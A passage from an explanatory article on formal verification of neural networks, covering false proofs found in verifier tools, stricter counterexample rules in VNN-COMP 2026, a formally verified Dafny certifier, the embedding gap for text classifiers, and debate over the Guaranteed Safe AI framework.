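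Three of the four verifiers tested gave false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so on up to 10 of the 20 problems with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its average. The cause was auto_LiRPA, a software library that both verifiers use to compute bounds. It computed them as if the distance from one window to the next always equaled the width of a window, and it returned wrong bounds without a warning when the distance was different. Because both verifiers used this code, agreement between them was not independent confirmation. The library's developers corrected the error, and both verifiers were updated to the new version.

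The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs, 19 of them on vision transformers. Its developers suspected a problem in how it used a commercial solver but had not found the cause. PyRAT, the fourth verifier, and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, but neither could handle the transformers. PyRAT also found none of the hidden counterexamples. It avoided errors on these problems by not answering, which is safe but isn't evidence that its proofs are right elsewhere.

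Tools still produced false proofs after the fixes, including NeuralSAT and CORA in the 2025 competition. The planted counterexamples there came from a version of SoundnessBench in which, as Kaulen and colleagues state, every instance has one. A team could therefore avoid errors on it by making its tool never answer "holds". Zhou and colleagues had mixed in ordinary problems to prevent this.

### Stricter rules for counterexamples

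The organisers of the 2026 competition changed how they judge a claimed counterexample. In earlier years they accepted some that missed the specification by a small amount, to allow for rounding. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that this tolerance can change the problem. A network may be robust to changes of up to 0.1 but not to changes of 0.100001. One tool could then prove the specification while another "refuted" it with an input just outside the allowed range, and the organisers might have to accept both answers.

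α,β-CROWN won again under the new rules, which require a counterexample's input to lie exactly inside the specified set. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of a reference program. If the output violates the specification exactly, the counterexample counts, and any tool that answered "holds" loses 150 points, whereas a correct answer earns 10. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but no other tool loses any. Ladner and colleagues concede that this procedure makes the judgement reproducible but doesn't settle borderline cases for other machines.

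### Proving the certifier correct

Testing can reveal bugs in a verifier, but a proof about its code can rule out whole classes of them. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) produced such a proof in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*. They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker that tries to prove the code meets its specification.

Tobler and colleagues found flaws in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues, which rests on a sound mathematical idea. One bug made it certify any input whose scores were all equal, at every ε, although a tiny change could alter the label. Another bug could make the Lipschitz constant L far too small. On an MNIST network with manipulated weights, the certifier reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at ε = 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

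The design itself had a further weakness. To compute L, a certifier needs the norm of each layer's weight matrix (the most it can stretch a vector). Leino and colleagues used a method that approaches the norm from below. If it stops early, L is too small and certificates can be false. Tobler and colleagues used *Gram iteration*, which approaches the norm from above. It relies on two facts about a matrix M:

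‖M‖ ≤ ‖M‖_F and ‖M‖² = ‖MᵀM‖,

where ‖M‖_F is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. Take a matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, whose norm is 2. The first fact gives the bound √5, or 2.24. Applying it to MᵀM, which has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and taking the square root gives 2.03. One more round gives 2.001. Each of these is a valid upper bound, so the program can stop at any time.

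On CIFAR-10, the verified certifier reached a certified accuracy of 35.95% at ε = 0.141, only 0.22 points less than the unverified one on the same network. Computing L with exact fractions was slow, taking 20 minutes for Fashion-MNIST and hours for CIFAR-10, but each image then took only about 8 milliseconds.

The larger drawback is that the networks must be simple, with only fully connected layers, ReLUs and no constant offsets. The best unverified result on CIFAR-10 at the same ε was 78.1%, from a more advanced design. Murray's later certifier computes L for the CIFAR-10 network in under 20 seconds, but it provides less assurance. Although the proof assistant Rocq has checked its theory, the program is unverified Python code that Murray tested against the earlier certifier.

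A verifier can also write out a proof of each answer for a separate program to check. A bug in the verifier then does no harm unless the checker has one too. Zhou and colleagues note that such verifiers exist, but the method works only for the verifier it was built into.

### What the specification leaves out

A certificate for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel does not cover a digit shifted one pixel to the right. At the edge of a stroke, the shift can turn a black pixel white, which is ten times the permitted change. Rotating the digit has a similar effect.

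An engineer can write a separate specification for rotation, with the angle as a variable and a formula for each pixel's brightness, because geometry determines how a rotated image looks. No such formula exists for a kind of scene that is new to the network. If a car's camera records an overturned lorry for the first time, no certificate about small changes to earlier photographs applies, and nobody can list in advance all the images that should count as lorries.

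For text, the specification may cover many inputs and still miss nearly all the relevant ones. A language model turns each sentence into a vector, called its embedding, and the verifier proves that every vector in a box around that embedding gets the same label. Most of those vectors may not correspond to any sentence. Suppose that each embedding has 30 numbers and that embeddings are spread evenly over a range of width 1 in each. A box of width 0.2 then fills about one part in 10^21 of the space, so the chance that it contains any of a billion other sentences is about one in a trillion. A box can therefore contain infinitely many vectors and still be very unlikely to contain another sentence. Real embeddings cluster, so sentences with similar meanings are closer together than in this example.

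In their work on verifying language classifiers, Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the *embedding gap*. They describe a trade-off in which smaller regions around a sentence are easier to verify but less likely to contain rewordings of it. WARP's certificates have the same weakness, because their radii were far too small to reach the attacked texts.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs for much more capable systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

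The specification therefore covers consequences as well as outputs. For an AI system that runs a power grid, the world model might describe how each switching decision changes the load on every line, and the specification might forbid overloads. The guarantee can be probabilistic. For example, it could be a proof that, if the world model is right, the chance of an overload is below one in a million per year.

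Dickson (2024) objects that the world model and the specification are the weak points. A proof is about symbols, and only observation can show that the symbols describe the world correctly. He argues that the most serious threats from AI involve systems too complex to model accurately enough, and that even a good model would need detailed data about the current state of the world. A correct proof based on a poor model would give false confidence.

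Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this objection, since their framework's guarantees hold only relative to the world model. They answer that the model can include uncertainty, for example by allowing for several possible explanations of the data, all of which the proof must then cover. This helps when engineers know what they are unsure about, such as tomorrow's demand for electricity, but not when the model omits a mechanism that nobody thought to include. The proposal is therefore most plausible for systems with a limited task and well-understood surroundings, and least plausible for a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of people.

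Recent work has mainly improved the verifier and the language of specifications. Murray developed his Rocq proofs with the help of Claude Code and ChatGPT, which suggests that AI can make such proofs easier to write. He still reviewed the definitions, assumptions and main theorem statements himself, because a proof assistant cannot check whether a theorem matches what its author meant.

The 2026 verification competition also introduced a new specification format, VNN-LIB 2.0. Ladner and colleagues report that, unlike its predecessor, it can express nonlinear conditions and properties that involve several networks. An engineer could use it to specify a property of a controller and a second network that predicts how the controller's surroundings will respond. The verifier would then prove the property for the two networks together, but the engineer would still have to test whether the second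 network's predictions are correct.
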